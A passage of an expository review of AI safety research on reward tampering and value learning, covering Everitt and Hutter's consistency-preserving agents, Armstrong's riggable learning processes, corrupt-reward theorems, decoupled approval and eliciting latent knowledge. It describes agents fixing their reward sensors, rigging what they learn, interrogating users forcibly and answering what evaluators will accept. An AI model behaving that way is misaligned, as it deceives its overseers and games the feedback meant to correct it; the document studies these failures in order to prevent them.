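By the agent's initial beliefs, losing is worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, while a neutral game is worth 0. It ought to avoid losing. But suppose it loses and also fixes its sensor to read 1. Only *u*₂ gives 1 for a lost game, so the agent's new probability for *u*₂ would be

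*C*(*u*₂ | lost, 1) = (1/3 × 1) / (2/3 × 0 + 1/3 × 1) = 1

The agent would then be certain that losing is good, so it would give this action a value of 1 and choose it. Everitt and Hutter describe the agent as optimising its evidence to support a less likely utility function that is easier to satisfy.

A reward maximiser that fixes its sensor at 1 receives the same reward whether it loses the game or keeps it neutral. But neither candidate utility function gives 1 for a neutral game, so the value learner's update is undefined if it fixes its sensor at 1 and keeps the game neutral. Everitt and Hutter assign this action a value of 0, because both candidates value a neutral game at 0. On these figures, the value learner has to lose the game to make the false reward believable, which does more harm than a reward maximiser needs to do.

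An agent that took its own sensors into account would not make this mistake. It would know that the sensor reads 1 whatever the referee decides, so the reading would leave its beliefs at 2/3 and 1/3, and losing would still be worth −1/3. In an appendix, Everitt and Hutter consider building such an agent. It would need a description of how each state distorts the inner reward, and could then maximise the inner reward it expects. They fear that this description is too hard to write in most cases. For instance, if the agent represents states in a neural network, its designers may be unable to tell which states involve tampering.

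### Consistency-preserving actions

Their solution is to restrict what the agent may do, using only its two sets of beliefs. They call an action consistency-preserving if

*B*(*r* | *s*) = *C*(*r* | *s*)

for every reward *r* and every state *s* that the action might lead to. The agent then picks the action with the highest *V*(*a*) among those that pass this test. When the chess agent considers losing with its sensor fixed at 1, *B*(1 | *s*) is 1 and *C*(1 | *s*) is 1/3, so it may not take that action. The designers do not need to list the ways of tampering or to find the sensors in the agent's representation. They only need to query the agent's beliefs for two probabilities.

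Everitt and Hutter prove that a permitted action leaves the agent's average forecast of its later beliefs equal to its present beliefs. Let *C*(*r* | *s*, *u*) be 1 if *u* gives reward *r* in state *s*, and 0 otherwise. By Bayes' rule, the average of the later probability of *u*, over the rewards the agent expects to see, is

Σᵣ *B*(*r* | *s*) · *C*(*u* | *s*, *r*) = Σᵣ *B*(*r* | *s*) · *C*(*u*) · *C*(*r* | *s*, *u*) / *C*(*r* | *s*)

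Because the action is permitted, *B*(*r* | *s*) cancels with *C*(*r* | *s*), leaving *C*(*u*) · Σᵣ *C*(*r* | *s*, *u*). The sum is 1 because each utility function gives exactly one reward in each state, so the result is *C*(*u*).

Everitt and Hutter call an action with this property "expected ethics preserving". They adapted the idea from *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015), which examined more generally how an agent might influence what it learns about value. The agent can still learn from what it observes after such an action. Everitt and Hutter compare this to checking a fridge for milk, where seeing the milk should be evidence that it is there but deciding to look should not. If the chess agent loses with working sensors, it has a 2/3 chance of seeing −1 and becoming certain of *u*₁, and a 1/3 chance of seeing 1 and becoming certain of *u*₂, so the probability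 it assigns to *u*₁ afterwards is still 2/3 on average.

The converse also holds if, for each reward the agent might see, at least one candidate would give it. The average above then equals *C*(*u*) times *B*(*r* | *s*) / *C*(*r* | *s*), where *r* is the reward that *u* gives. This equals *C*(*u*) for every candidate only if *B* and *C* agree on the probability of every reward. In this setting, the test on rewards is therefore equivalent to Armstrong's principle, but easier to check.

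Their main result, Theorem 14, follows by substitution. In the formula for *V*(*a*), one can first add up *B*(*r* | *s*) · *C*(*u* | *s*, *r*) over rewards. For a permitted action this sum is *C*(*u*), so

*V*(*a*) = Σ *B*(*s* | *a*) · *C*(*u*) · *u*(*s*)

The observed reward no longer appears in the calculation. The agent ranks its permitted actions by the states they lead to, using its current beliefs about which utility function is right. It behaves like an agent whose utility for each state is the average of the candidate utilities, weighted by those beliefs. Everitt and Hutter conclude that it avoids wireheading in the same sense as an agent with a known utility function.

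They also expect the method to work for other kinds of evidence about value. In inverse reinforcement learning, the agent infers what a person wants from what the person does. In one version of apprenticeship learning, the agent asks the person what to do. Either agent might corrupt what it sees to learn an easier goal. For a single step, the same proof applies, because it requires only that the probabilities of all possible evidence sum to 1 under each candidate function. The test then requires the agent's forecast of the person's behaviour to match what the candidate functions predict.

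### Recalculating the second chess example

Example 19 returns to the chess agent to show which actions the test permits. Everitt and Hutter state that two kinds of sensor tampering, fixing the sensor at 0 and swapping 1 and −1, pass the test whether the game is neutral or lost. They reason that both keep the relative likelihood of evidence for *u*₁ and *u*₂ the same. A calculation from the definition gives a different result.

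| Action | Rewards the agent expects to see (*B*) | Rewards the candidates would give (*C*) | Permitted? | Value without the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, working sensor | 0 | 0 | Yes | 0 |
| Neutral, fixed at 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes | 0 |
| Neutral, signs swapped | 0 | 0 | Yes | 0 |
| Lost, working sensor | −1 (2/3) or 1 (1/3) | −1 (2/3) or 1 (1/3) | Yes | −1/3 |
| Lost, fixed at 0 | 0 | −1 (2/3) or 1 (1/3) | No | Undefined |
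| Lost, signs swapped | 1 (2/3) or −1 (1/3) | −1 (2/3) or 1 (1/3) | No | 1/3 |
| Lost, fixed at 1 | 1 | −1 (2/3) or 1 (1/3) | No | 1 |

Both kinds of tampering pass in the neutral game, where the inner reward is 0 and neither changes it, but they fail in the lost game. With the sensor fixed at 0, the agent is sure to see a reward that neither candidate would give. With the signs swapped, the odds in favour of *u*₁ change from 2:1 to 1:2.

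The example's conclusion still holds. The agent stays neutral because every permitted way of doing so is worth 0, while every permitted way of losing is worth −1/3. But the mistake matters to anyone building the test, because if the agent could swap the signs in a lost game, doing so would be worth 1/3 and the agent would lose on purpose.

The test allows a lot of tampering. With three possible rewards there are 27 delusion functions, so the agent has 54 possible actions. The test permits 12 of them, and only two of those leave the sensor working normally.

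If the two candidates were equally likely, swapping the signs would pass even in the lost game, because the agent would expect 1 and −1 equally often with or without the swap. But the swap would make the agent believe the opposite of the truth. If *u*₁ were true, the referee would issue −1, the agent would see 1, and it would become certain of *u*₂. Its average later belief would still equal its present belief, because it would be wrong in both directions equally often. Theorem 14 establishes only that the agent has nothing to gain from the swap. In a note to the conference version, Everitt and Hutter accept that an agent might delude itself through a permitted action, but consider this implausible when it has no incentive to do so.

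### The toy experiment

Everitt and Hutter tested both kinds of agent in a small simulation with 20 states. Each state combines one of five inner states with one of four sensor conditions. The sensor can work normally, reverse the sign of the reward, always read −3 or always read 3. Rewards are whole numbers from −3 to 3. The ten candidate utility functions are built from constants, straight lines and sine waves, and simpler functions have a higher prior probability. The agent can go directly to any state.

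The reward maximiser always chose a state where the sensor reads 3. The constrained agent first inferred *C*(*u*) from two states that it knew to be free of delusion. In such a state, the probability that the agent assigns to each reward should equal the total weight of the candidate utility functions that would produce it. Each state therefore supplies seven equations, one for each reward, which is too few to determine ten unknown weights, but two well-chosen states were enough. The agent recovered the weights very accurately and chose from its permitted actions, which under most settings led only to states with working sensors. Sign reversal usually failed the test because the prior was not symmetric.

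The simulation mostly confirms the algebra. Its agents began with correct beliefs about how every sensor condition affects the reward, which a real agent would have to learn. Everitt and Hutter also defined the ten candidate utility functions over all 20 states, so the same inner state can have different utilities under different sensor conditions. The candidates therefore do not meet the inner-state condition, and the simulation does not show how the agent behaves when they do.

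### What the result assumes

Theorem 14 applies only to permitted actions, so its usefulness depends on whether the test permits the right ones. Everitt and Hutter assume that *B* and *C* agree in every state without delusion. Otherwise the test would forbid honest actions. They suggest obtaining *C* from *B*, as in the simulation, by running the agent in a few situations where the designers are sure that its sensors work. The choice of situation matters. In the chess example, a lost game with working sensors fixes the weight of *u*₁ at 2/3, but a neutral game gives no information about the weight because both candidates give 0. Everitt and Hutter leave open what to do when no weighting of the candidates fits *B*. They also ask whether two priors that favour simple programs, like AIXI's, would agree closely enough.

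They further assume that the agent always has at least one permitted action. This is a strong assumption, because the test applies to every state an action might lead to, however improbable. If every action carries a one-in-a-billion risk of jamming the sensor at 1, and the agent's model includes this risk, the agent may do nothing.

Everitt and Hutter ask whether the test could hold on average over the states an action might lead to, instead of in each one. The formula in Theorem 14 would still hold. As long as the update is defined, *V*(*a*) is the reward the agent expects to see, and if *B* and *C* agree on average about each reward, this equals the expected utility under *C*(*u*). But the agent would be less protected against learning the wrong utility function. Suppose an action leads to one of two states with equal probability, *u*₁ gives 1 in the first and −1 in the second, and *u*₂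 does the reverse. Swapping the sign of the reward the agent sees leaves the overall chance of seeing 1 at one half, so it passes the averaged test. The agent then becomes certain of the wrong function whichever state occurs.

To justify treating the observed reward as the inner reward, Everitt and Hutter also assume that delusion occurs only when the agent deliberately chooses it. They argue that interfering with a sensor usually takes deliberate effort, which an agent with nothing to gain will not make. They do not claim that the agent will never delude itself by accident or that nobody else will interfere with its sensors.

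Accidents may be a bigger problem than this suggests. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes a household robot that gets the maximum reward by standing in the shower, because the water short-circuits its reward sensor. If a constrained agent foresaw this, *B* and *C* would differ on the shower's reward and the agent would have to stay out. If it did not foresee it, it might step in, see the maximum reward, and discard every candidate function that does not value standing in the shower. *B* and *C* would then match, so the test would permit the shower. The test can therefore exclude tampering only if the agent predicts its effect before treating the resulting reward as evidence.

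The approach also depends on the class of candidate utility functions. If no candidate depends on the condition of the sensors, neither does their weighted average, and the inner-state theorem applies. But the class might include a function that equates utility with the sensor's reading. Everitt and Hutter point out that such a function fits the observed reward whether or not the agent is deluded. They hope its prior weight would be too small to matter.

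A small prior weight gives little protection against an accident. Suppose this function has a prior probability of one in a million, and the sensor jams at 1 during a neutral game. Both *u*₁ and *u*₂ give 0 for a neutral game, so the agent discards them and becomes certain that it should value sensor readings. Fixing the sensor at 1 would then pass the test and have the highest possible value. The update is so drastic because it assumes that the observed reward always equals the inner reward.

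If the class contained every possible function from states to rewards, and all of them were equally likely, the agent would learn nothing from a reward in one state about any other state. The designers therefore have to choose a prior under which rewards in familiar states are informative about unfamiliar ones, even though they don't have to write the right utility function themselves.

### When the beliefs only roughly agree

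A learned *B* and a learned *C* will rarely match exactly, so a practical test would need a tolerance, ε, within which the two probabilities count as equal. Everitt and Hutter leave the effect of such approximations open, but some of it can be derived from their definitions.

If the tolerance is too tight, the test first forbids honest actions in the states where the agent has most to learn. Suppose *B* gives −1 a probability of 0.66 in a lost game with working sensors, while *C* gives it 2/3. An exact test forbids the honest loss but still permits the neutral game, because both candidates give 0 there whatever their weights. In general, errors in the weights affect the test only in states where the candidates disagree, which are also the only states where a reward could help the agent choose between them.

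A looser tolerance lets in some tampering that pays. With the seven rewards of the simulation, a permitted action can appear better than it is by as much as

ε · (3 + 2 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 2 + 3) = 12ε

so a tolerance of 0.01 allows a false gain of up to 0.12. This could change the agent's choice whenever the best honest action has a smaller lead.

Tampering passes the test most easily when the agent is nearly certain of the reward. Suppose the agent is 99.5% sure that a state is worth 1 and thinks it is otherwise worth −1. Fixing the sensor at 1 raises the probability of seeing 1 by only 0.005, which is within a tolerance of 0.01. It also raises the value of the action from 0.99 to 1, so the agent has a small incentive to tamper, and tampering removes the only reading that could have corrected it. If the agent were completely certain, fixing the sensor would pass even a test with no tolerance,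 but the agent would gain nothing from it. As the agent learns and its remaining candidate utility functions come to agree, the test permits more kinds of tampering.

### Acting more than once

All of these results are for an agent that takes one action and receives one reward. This is a serious limitation because what an agent learns from a reward is useful only for later decisions. In Theorem 14, the value of an honest loss is −1/3 regardless of how much the agent would learn from it. If the chess agent instead plays three games and honestly loses the first, it has a 1/3 chance of learning that losing is good and then earning 1 in each of the other two. Its expected total is −1/3 + 2/3 = 1/3, compared with 0 if it always stays neutral.

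Everitt and Hutter expect their agent to prefer informative rewards, and they note that altering a signal can never make it more informative. This gives the agent a reason to keep its sensors working only if it has later decisions to make, as with the food-serving agent and its camera. Over a longer life, an agent that maximised its current best estimate would resist learning. Partly to avoid this, Everitt and Hutter designed their agent to judge outcomes by its future beliefs, but they do not prove that the design succeeds.

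The test would also run into problems if the agent acted repeatedly. The test lets the chess agent swap the signs on its sensor during a neutral game, because a reward of 0 stays 0. If the swap persists, every later action that leads to a lost game fails the test, so the agent can no longer find out whether losing is bad. A version for many steps would have to account for an action's effect on later rewards as well as the next one.

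No such version of the test seems to have been published. Everitt and colleagues studied repeated action in 2017, but without the consistency constraint. They prove that an agent that treats observed reward only as evidence about true reward can do almost as badly as possible, even in environments chosen to be easy. In their proof, the agent cannot find out which states give false rewards, and it settles on a state with the highest observed reward. Everitt and Hutter conclude more generally in their 2018 report that if the only feedback is a number for the current situation, a good situation and a bad one that looks good can produce the same data.

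## When the evidence about value can be steered or corrupted

An agent that learns its goal from rewards, answers or demonstrations must not be able to influence that evidence so that it learns an easier goal. It also needs a way to notice when the evidence is false. Theorists have mostly studied these requirements separately, beginning with agents that steer what they learn.

### Cake or death

Everitt and Hutter adapted a principle from Armstrong's 2015 paper for their consistency test. The paper uses a deliberately absurd example in which an agent is undecided between a utility function that counts cakes and one that counts deaths, and gives each a probability of 0.5. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask which function is right.

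Suppose the agent has worked out that the answer would be "cake". If it asks, it will value only cake, bake one, and get a utility of 1. If it doesn't ask, it will stay undecided and cause three deaths, worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so it doesn't ask. Like Dewey's value learner, it scores each future by the values it would hold in that future, but here it can choose those values by deciding whether to ask. If it could instead make three cakes or one death, asking would be worth 3, and it would ask.

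Armstrong's principle of conservation of expected ethics rules this out. Whatever the agent does, its expected later probability for each utility function must equal its present probability. An agent that knows the answer will be "cake" must therefore already favour cake.

The principle turns out to be too weak. Suppose the agent can make three of one item and only one of the other, and will find out which is easier before it acts. It expects a utility of 1.5, because it will make three of the easier item. Now suppose that, if it asks, a reliable source will reply that the right item is the harder one. It would then make one of the right item, for a utility of 1, so again it avoids asking. Yet asking leaves its average probability for cake at 0.5, because either item could be the harder one. Armstrong therefore requires the equality to hold given any fact *f*:

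E[*P*(*u* | *f*, *a*)] = *P*(*u* | *f*) for every utility function *u* and action *a*

If cake is the easy item, asking would lower the probability that cake is right from 0.5 to 0, which this condition forbids. Armstrong admits that it isn't clear how to build an agent that satisfies the condition, and that the condition may be too strong to be useful.

### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

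*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike et al., 2020) studies agents that learn their reward function while acting on it. It describes a learning process by *P*(*R* | *h*), the probability that *R* is the right reward function given a complete history *h*. In its running example, a child chooses a career by asking one parent and accepting the answer. Being a banker is worth 10 under the banker's reward function, *R*_B, and being a doctor is worth 1 under the doctor's, *R*_D.

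A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if the right reward function depends only on the environment μ, so that the history matters only as evidence about which environment is the true one:

*P*(*R* | *h*) = Σ *P*(*R* | μ) · *P*(μ | *h*)

with the sum running over environments. A process is *unriggable* if the agent's policy cannot change the reward function it will end up with on average. To state this exactly, let *e*(*h*) be the average of the candidate reward functions, weighted by *P*(*R* | *h*). From any point in the agent's life, the expected final value of *e* must then be the same for every policy. If it isn't, the process is riggable.

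Which definition applies depends on what the child believes about the parents. If the child is sure they would give the same answer, the process is uninfluenceable, because asking either one reveals something already settled. If the child is sure the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child in effect chooses the career by choosing which parent to ask.

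If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the process is unriggable, because asking either parent gives an even chance of each career. But it is influenceable, because in the environment where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", *R*_B and *R*_D would both have to be right. The child would be certain of *R*_B after asking the mother and of *R*_D after asking the father.

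Riggable processes can lead to plainly bad decisions. Suppose the child's parents are sure to disagree, and asking the mother loses 1 point of reward under either reward function. Asking the father is then better by 1 whichever function is right. The agent asks the mother anyway, because it will then score itself as a banker and get 10 − 1 = 9, instead of scoring itself as a doctor and getting 1. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an optimal agent with an unriggable process never accepts a loss that is certain under every candidate reward function. For any riggable process, some relabelling of the reward functions makes an optimal agent accept such a loss.

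Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because averaging the formula above over the histories that a policy might produce gives a result that depends only on the agent's present beliefs about the environment, which its later policy cannot change. An unriggable process need not be uninfluenceable, but there is always an uninfluenceable process, perhaps over a larger set of environments, with the same *e*(*h*) and so the same optimal behaviour. This matching process can be strange. For the child with two independent parents, one such process treats 1.5*R*_B − 0.5*R*_D as the right function when both parents would say "banker", so for a given *R*_B, doing better by the doctor's standard lowers the child's reward.

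An unriggable process can still lead to very bad behaviour. Armstrong and colleagues imagine a chess program that plays white or black depending on a coin toss, with a reward function that favours its own side. Before the toss, it can swap the two reward functions without swapping sides, so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins. Each function is still equally likely, so the process is unriggable. The program makes the swap because losing a game on purpose is much easier than winning one. A similar swap passed Everitt and Hutter's test when their two candidates were equally likely, but their agent had nothing to gain from it because it acted only once. Armstrong's stricter condition would forbid the chess program's swap, because the swap reverses the program's goal when the coin lands heads.

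### Direct learning

Everitt and colleagues' 2021 paper on reward tampering analyses two designs that aim to be uninfluenceable. In direct learning, the agent maximises a fixed intended reward function θ* that it never sees. It treats the data *D* that the user provides only as evidence about θ*. One version is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, where *D* consists of the user's own actions.

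The agent cannot tamper with θ*, but it can affect the data. Everitt and colleagues claim that its only instrumental goal for the data is to make them more informative about θ*, because every path from the data to a reward in their causal influence diagrams passes through the agent's later actions. They assume that neither the data nor θ* directly affects the state of the world, and that the reward for a state doesn't depend on the data. In the grid of rocks and diamonds, such an agent goes to the user as soon as possible if it knows that the user's correction is trustworthy.

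This leaves the agent with a motive to extract information, which can be harmful. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates the user to learn more about the user's preferences.

The weak point is the likelihood, *P*(*D* | θ*, *s*, *a*), which is the probability of the user's data given each possible intention and situation. The agent never observes θ*, so it cannot learn the likelihood from experience, and the designers have to specify it. Designers often assume that the user acts roughly rationally, so that better actions are more probable, but this assumption does not describe corrupted data. Suppose the agent thinks the user is equally likely to want rocks or diamonds, and its likelihood treats the user's messages as 95% reliable in all circumstances. If a fault then fixes the message at "rocks", the agent's probability for rocks rises to 0.95, whereas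 it would stay at 0.5 if the likelihood accounted for the fault. A bad likelihood can also make the agent dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative.

Direct learning also assumes there is one fixed function to learn. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) drops this assumption and models people whose reward functions change, partly because of what the AI system does. The same event can then be good by a person's earlier preferences and bad by their later ones. The paper finds that in such settings, existing alignment techniques may systematically encourage AI systems to influence people in questionable ways.

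### What the user would have said

Armstrong and colleagues introduce the second design with the example of an envelope. If an agent has to maximise the reward function that someone wrote in the envelope an hour ago, it cannot influence its goal. If it has to maximise whatever reward function the envelope will contain in an hour, it can choose its goal by writing the note itself. If it has to maximise what the envelope would have contained in an hour had nobody switched the agent on, it can still write a note, but that note is no evidence of what would otherwise have been there.

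To apply this to any learning process, the designers choose a safe policy, π. The right reward function in environment μ is then whatever the process would have produced under that policy:

*P*(*R* | μ) = Σ *P*(*h* | π, μ) · *P*(*R* | *h*)

with the sum running over complete histories. The agent is free to follow a different policy, but it scores the results by this counterfactual reward function.

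Armstrong and colleagues compare such an agent with an ordinary learner in a small grid. Money lies one step north and a stethoscope one step south. The reward function *R*_B gives 10 for the money, and *R*_D gives 1 for the stethoscope. The father is one step away and the mother is two, and each step subtracts 0.1 from the reward. An agent that has asked neither parent gives the two functions equal weight. The safe policy goes to the mother, so her answer counts as correct.

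| Parents' answers, as the agent expects them | What the ordinary learner does | Its correct reward | Counterfactual agent's correct reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |
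| Both the same, either equally likely | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the counterfactual agent already knows what the mother would say and goes straight to the money. In the second, the ordinary learner also knows what it would hear, so it avoids asking. Under its undecided values, the money is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9, whereas asking would leave it with less than 1. The comparison somewhat favours the counterfactual agent, because the safe policy also defines the correct answer. If that policy had led to the father, his answer would have been treated as correct instead.

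Everitt and colleagues make a claim about this design that parallels the one for direct learning. If the reward function is private, uninformative and state-based, in the senses given earlier, the agent's only instrumental goal for its actual reward function is to make it more informative about the counterfactual one. So the agent still has a motive to extract information.

The designers no longer have to write a likelihood, but the agent must be able to learn what would have happened under the safe policy. Everitt and colleagues say this is possible if the user's way of updating the function is stable and works the same in the actual and hypothetical worlds. The agent may also ignore a real correction that the user would not have made under the safe policy. For example, if the agent's behaviour causes a new kind of harm and the user objects, the user makes no such objection in the hypothetical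 world.

This is one case of a wider conflict between uninfluenceable learning and human correction. Armstrong and colleagues concede that a learning process that people can modify while the agent runs will almost certainly be riggable. Designers therefore have to settle a lot in advance, including what counts as "asking" and as a "parent". Everitt and colleagues propose a compromise: the agent's learning is uninfluenceable, but the agent is indifferent to changes in the learning process, so users can replace a process that causes trouble.

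### Rewards that may be false

An agent with no influence over its evidence can still learn something false. The 2017 paper by Everitt and colleagues asks what an agent can learn when some of its rewards are wrong for any reason, including software bugs and badly chosen scoring rules as well as hacked sensors. Their corrupt-reward decision problem adds two things to the usual states, actions and transition probabilities. One is a true reward *ř*(*s*) for each state, between 0 and 1, and the other is a corruption function *C*ₛ. In state *s*, the agent observes

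*r*(*s*) = *C*ₛ(*ř*(*s*))

The measure of failure is again regret, which here is how much less true reward the agent gets than an agent that knows the problem. Worst-case regret is the largest regret over all the problems the agent might face.

If every reward function and every corruption function is possible, no agent can do well. Each world then has a counterpart in which the true reward of every state is 1 − *ř*(*s*) instead of *ř*(*s*), but a different corruption function keeps the agent's observations the same. A policy therefore behaves identically in both worlds, and its total true rewards over *t* steps in the two worlds add up to *t*.

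Let *M* and *m* be the highest and lowest totals that any policy could get in the first world, and *G* the total that this policy gets. Its regret there is *M* − *G*. In the mirror world the best possible total is *t* − *m* and the policy gets *t* − *G*, so its regret is *G* − *m*. The two regrets add up to *M* − *m*, so at least one of them is half of that or more. Applying this to the world where *M* − *m* is largest gives the no-free-lunch theorem:

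worst-case regret of any policy ≥ ½ · worst-case regret of the worst policy

With two rooms, one good and one bad, an agent that picks at random already achieves this half, and no amount of experience can improve on it.

### Why uncertainty alone does not help

Real corruption is less arbitrary than this, so Everitt and colleagues add some favourable assumptions. They assume that the designers know certain states are safe, and that at most *q* of the remaining "risky" states are corrupt. They also assume that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that high true rewards are common, with at least half the risky states worth 0.5 or more, for instance.

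Even so, a Bayesian agent that treats observed reward only as evidence about true reward can have an average regret of 1 − 1/*n* per step, where *n* is the number of risky states. With 100 risky states, this regret is 0.99, and two corrupt states are enough to cause it.

The agent cannot correct a bad choice of state because the class of possible problems contains another world with exactly the same observations. In that world, the chosen state has the lowest true reward, 1/*n*, and the state with the lowest observed reward has a true reward of 1. The agent may well give this world some probability, but no observation could raise that probability, so the agent stays in the state it chose.

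This is a worst-case result. The Bayesian agent does as well as any agent could on average over its own prior. If corrupt states were scattered at random, it would rarely settle in one. But corruption matters most where it makes a state look attractive, as with the earlier robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower.

An agent without better evidence can limit the damage by optimising less hard. A quantilising agent picks at random among the states whose observed reward is above some threshold. Under the same assumptions and with a suitable threshold, its average regret is at most 1 − (1 − √(*q*/*N*))², where *N* is the number of states. This bound is about 0.06 if 0.1% of the states are corrupt.

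### States that report on other states

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns the reward of a state only by being in it, so it can't use information from other states to detect an inflated reward. Everitt and colleagues call feedback *decoupled* if the agent can learn about the reward of one state while it is in another.

Suppose there are two states, each worth 0 or 1, and at most one is corrupt. An ordinary agent sees a reward of 0 in the first and 1 in the second. The true rewards could be (0, 1), (0, 0) if the second state is corrupt, or (1, 1) if the first is. With decoupled feedback, the agent receives information in each state about the rewards of both. If it observes (0, 1) in both states, the true rewards must be (0, 1), because any other values would require both states to be corrupt.

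In general, the agent can learn the true reward function if every state meets at least one of two conditions:

- some safe state reports on it, or
- more than 2*q* states report on it.

In the second case, at most *q* reports are wrong, so the majority is right. Everitt and colleagues prove that the agent can then learn the true rewards in a finite expected number of steps, provided it can always get from any state to any other. Their bound assumes the agent explores at random. For 100 states, four actions and a longest expected journey of five steps, it is about 21 trillion steps. They also prove that the average regret of the Bayesian agent, which failed before, now falls to zero. The same reasoning now works because the agent's evidence bears on which rewards are false.

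The result assumes that corruption depends on where the agent is when it receives a report, not on which state the report describes. This is reasonable for a faulty sensor, because the household robot can ask someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is worth anything. The assumption fails if an evaluator is wrong about showers everywhere, since all the reports would then contain the same mistake.

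Repeated visits to the same state can't replace reports from elsewhere. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) shows that the median of the reward samples for each state and action can recover the true reward if most of those samples are uncorrupted. But the shower corrupts the reward on every visit, so the median there is as wrong as any single reading.

Everitt and colleagues' condition also exposes a weakness in direct learning. Corrupted data can mislead an agent that uses cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, although some researchers had argued informally that the method is immune because the agent uses its data only as evidence. The problem arises because a person's actions are mostly informative about nearby states. In a counterexample with two states, the agent always sees the person choosing to stay in the second one. Either the person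 prefers that state, or the agent misperceives the person's actions whenever the agent is there. Nothing the agent sees in the first state can tell it which explanation is right. If it thinks misperception is less likely, it stays in the second state forever, even if the person prefers the first.

### Separating the question from the action

Decoupling can also apply to actions. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) consider an agent that learns from a supervisor's approval, δ(*s*, *k*), of an action *k* in state *s*. Ordinarily the agent gets feedback on the action it has just taken, and that action may have tampered with the feedback. In their design, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy, carries out one, and asks the supervisor about the other.

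Suppose an agent can either work, which deserves an approval of 1, or press a button, which deserves 0. Pressing the button also adds 10 to whatever score arrives next. An ordinary agent sees 1 for working and 10 for pressing, so it learns to press. Suppose a decoupled agent presses half the time. Its questions about working get an average score of 1 + 5 = 6, and its questions about pressing get 0 + 5 = 5. The button adds 5 to both averages, so the agent still learns to work.

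Uesato and colleagues prove this for policy-gradient learning, which adjusts the parameters of a policy in proportion to the feedback. If tampering adds an amount *c* that doesn't depend on the question, the expected adjustment is

E[(δ(*s*, *k*) + *c*) · ∇log π(*k* | *s*)] = E[δ(*s*, *k*) · ∇log π(*k* | *s*)] + E[*c*] · E[∇log π(*k* | *s*)]

where ∇ denotes the gradient with respect to the parameters. The last term splits into a product because the agent chooses the question independently of the action that causes *c*. The expectation of ∇log π is always zero, so the term vanishes and tampering has no effect on the average direction of learning.

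The proof doesn't cover tampering that favours particular answers. If the button added 10 only to answers about pressing it, those answers would average 5, answers about working would average 1, and the agent would learn to press. The supervisor must also know the environment well enough to judge an action's long-term consequences, because the agent considers only the approval of its next action.

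This short horizon also removes the agent's reason to prepare for tampering several steps ahead. *MONA* (2025), which likewise combines one-step optimisation with approval, uses the path rule for causal diagrams to prove that such an agent has an incentive to control only the current step's state and rewards, whereas an ordinary agent has an incentive to control all later ones too. The one-step agent might still tamper within a single step, which is the case that decoupling addresses.

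### Using the evidence

A system may have evidence that settles the question and still use it badly. *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (Nik Khah, 2026) turns the no-free-lunch argument into a game with two buttons and a scorekeeper. When the reported payouts flip, either the buttons have swapped or the scorekeeper has started lying, and further reports cannot show which. One verified record of the true payout in a later round is enough to tell, because under the rules a scorekeeper who starts lying never stops.

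Nik Khah gave such a record to several language models, which had to answer immediately with a single letter. A Qwen model with 72 billion parameters caught every lying scorekeeper, but when nothing had changed, it also called an honest one a liar 38% of the time. It made no mistakes in those cases when the prompt stated the answer. The models were from 2024 and couldn't reason in writing first, so these results are weak evidence about stronger systems.

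A deeper difficulty remains even when all the feedback is correct. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) studies agents trained to answer questions about things their developers cannot observe. An honest agent reports what it believes, but another might predict which answer the evaluator will accept.

Suppose the question is whether there is food in the room, and the evaluator checks the answer against the camera. If nobody puts a photograph in front of the lens during training, both agents give the same answers and earn the same reward. Their answers differ only when a photograph appears later. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce the honest agent.

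Adding photographs to the training data does not help if they fool the evaluator, because the agent then earns the most reward by repeating the evaluator's mistakes. The theorem doesn't show how likely training is to produce either agent. It also doesn't rule out methods that examine both an agent's answers and how it arrives at them.

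## The environmental goals problem

If a photograph of food fools the camera and the person labelling its images, every label the agent receives is consistent with both producing food and producing photographs of food. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues made this a research topic called "generalizable environmental goals" in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016). They asked how to train a system to pursue a goal about the world so that it would not highly rate fooling all its sensors at once, even if it could.

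The paper, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), includes that last condition because its subject is systems far more capable than those of its time. A system that leaves its sensors alone only because it doesn't know how to fool them does not solve the problem by this standard. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), the text of a talk about the agenda, describes the aim as a system that keeps getting better at producing sandwiches as its abilities grow and never reaches a tipping point where it has an incentive to do something else.

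### What a designer would have to specify

Taylor and colleagues credit Dewey and Hibbard with a good general framework for agents that learn a utility function over states of the world. To use it, however, a designer has to supply three things:

- the type of the world-state, meaning the form in which the agent represents the world
- a prior over utility functions on those states
- a value-learning model, which relates utility functions and changes of state to observations, and so determines what the agent's observations imply about its goal

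Once all three are specified, defining the ideal agent is straightforward. Taylor and colleagues think that Everitt and Hutter's work on reward as evidence makes the value-learning model easier to specify but leaves the other two problems open. That assessment may be slightly generous, given the limits of Everitt and Hutter's single-action theorem.

The state type and the prior are hard to choose separately. A prior that favours simple utility functions helps only if "there is a sandwich in the room" is simple to express in the agent's representation. A learned representation may have a huge number of dimensions, and Taylor and colleagues see no guarantee that the right utility function will be a simple function of them. They therefore sketch a way to avoid writing the utility function.

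### One good example and a measure of similarity

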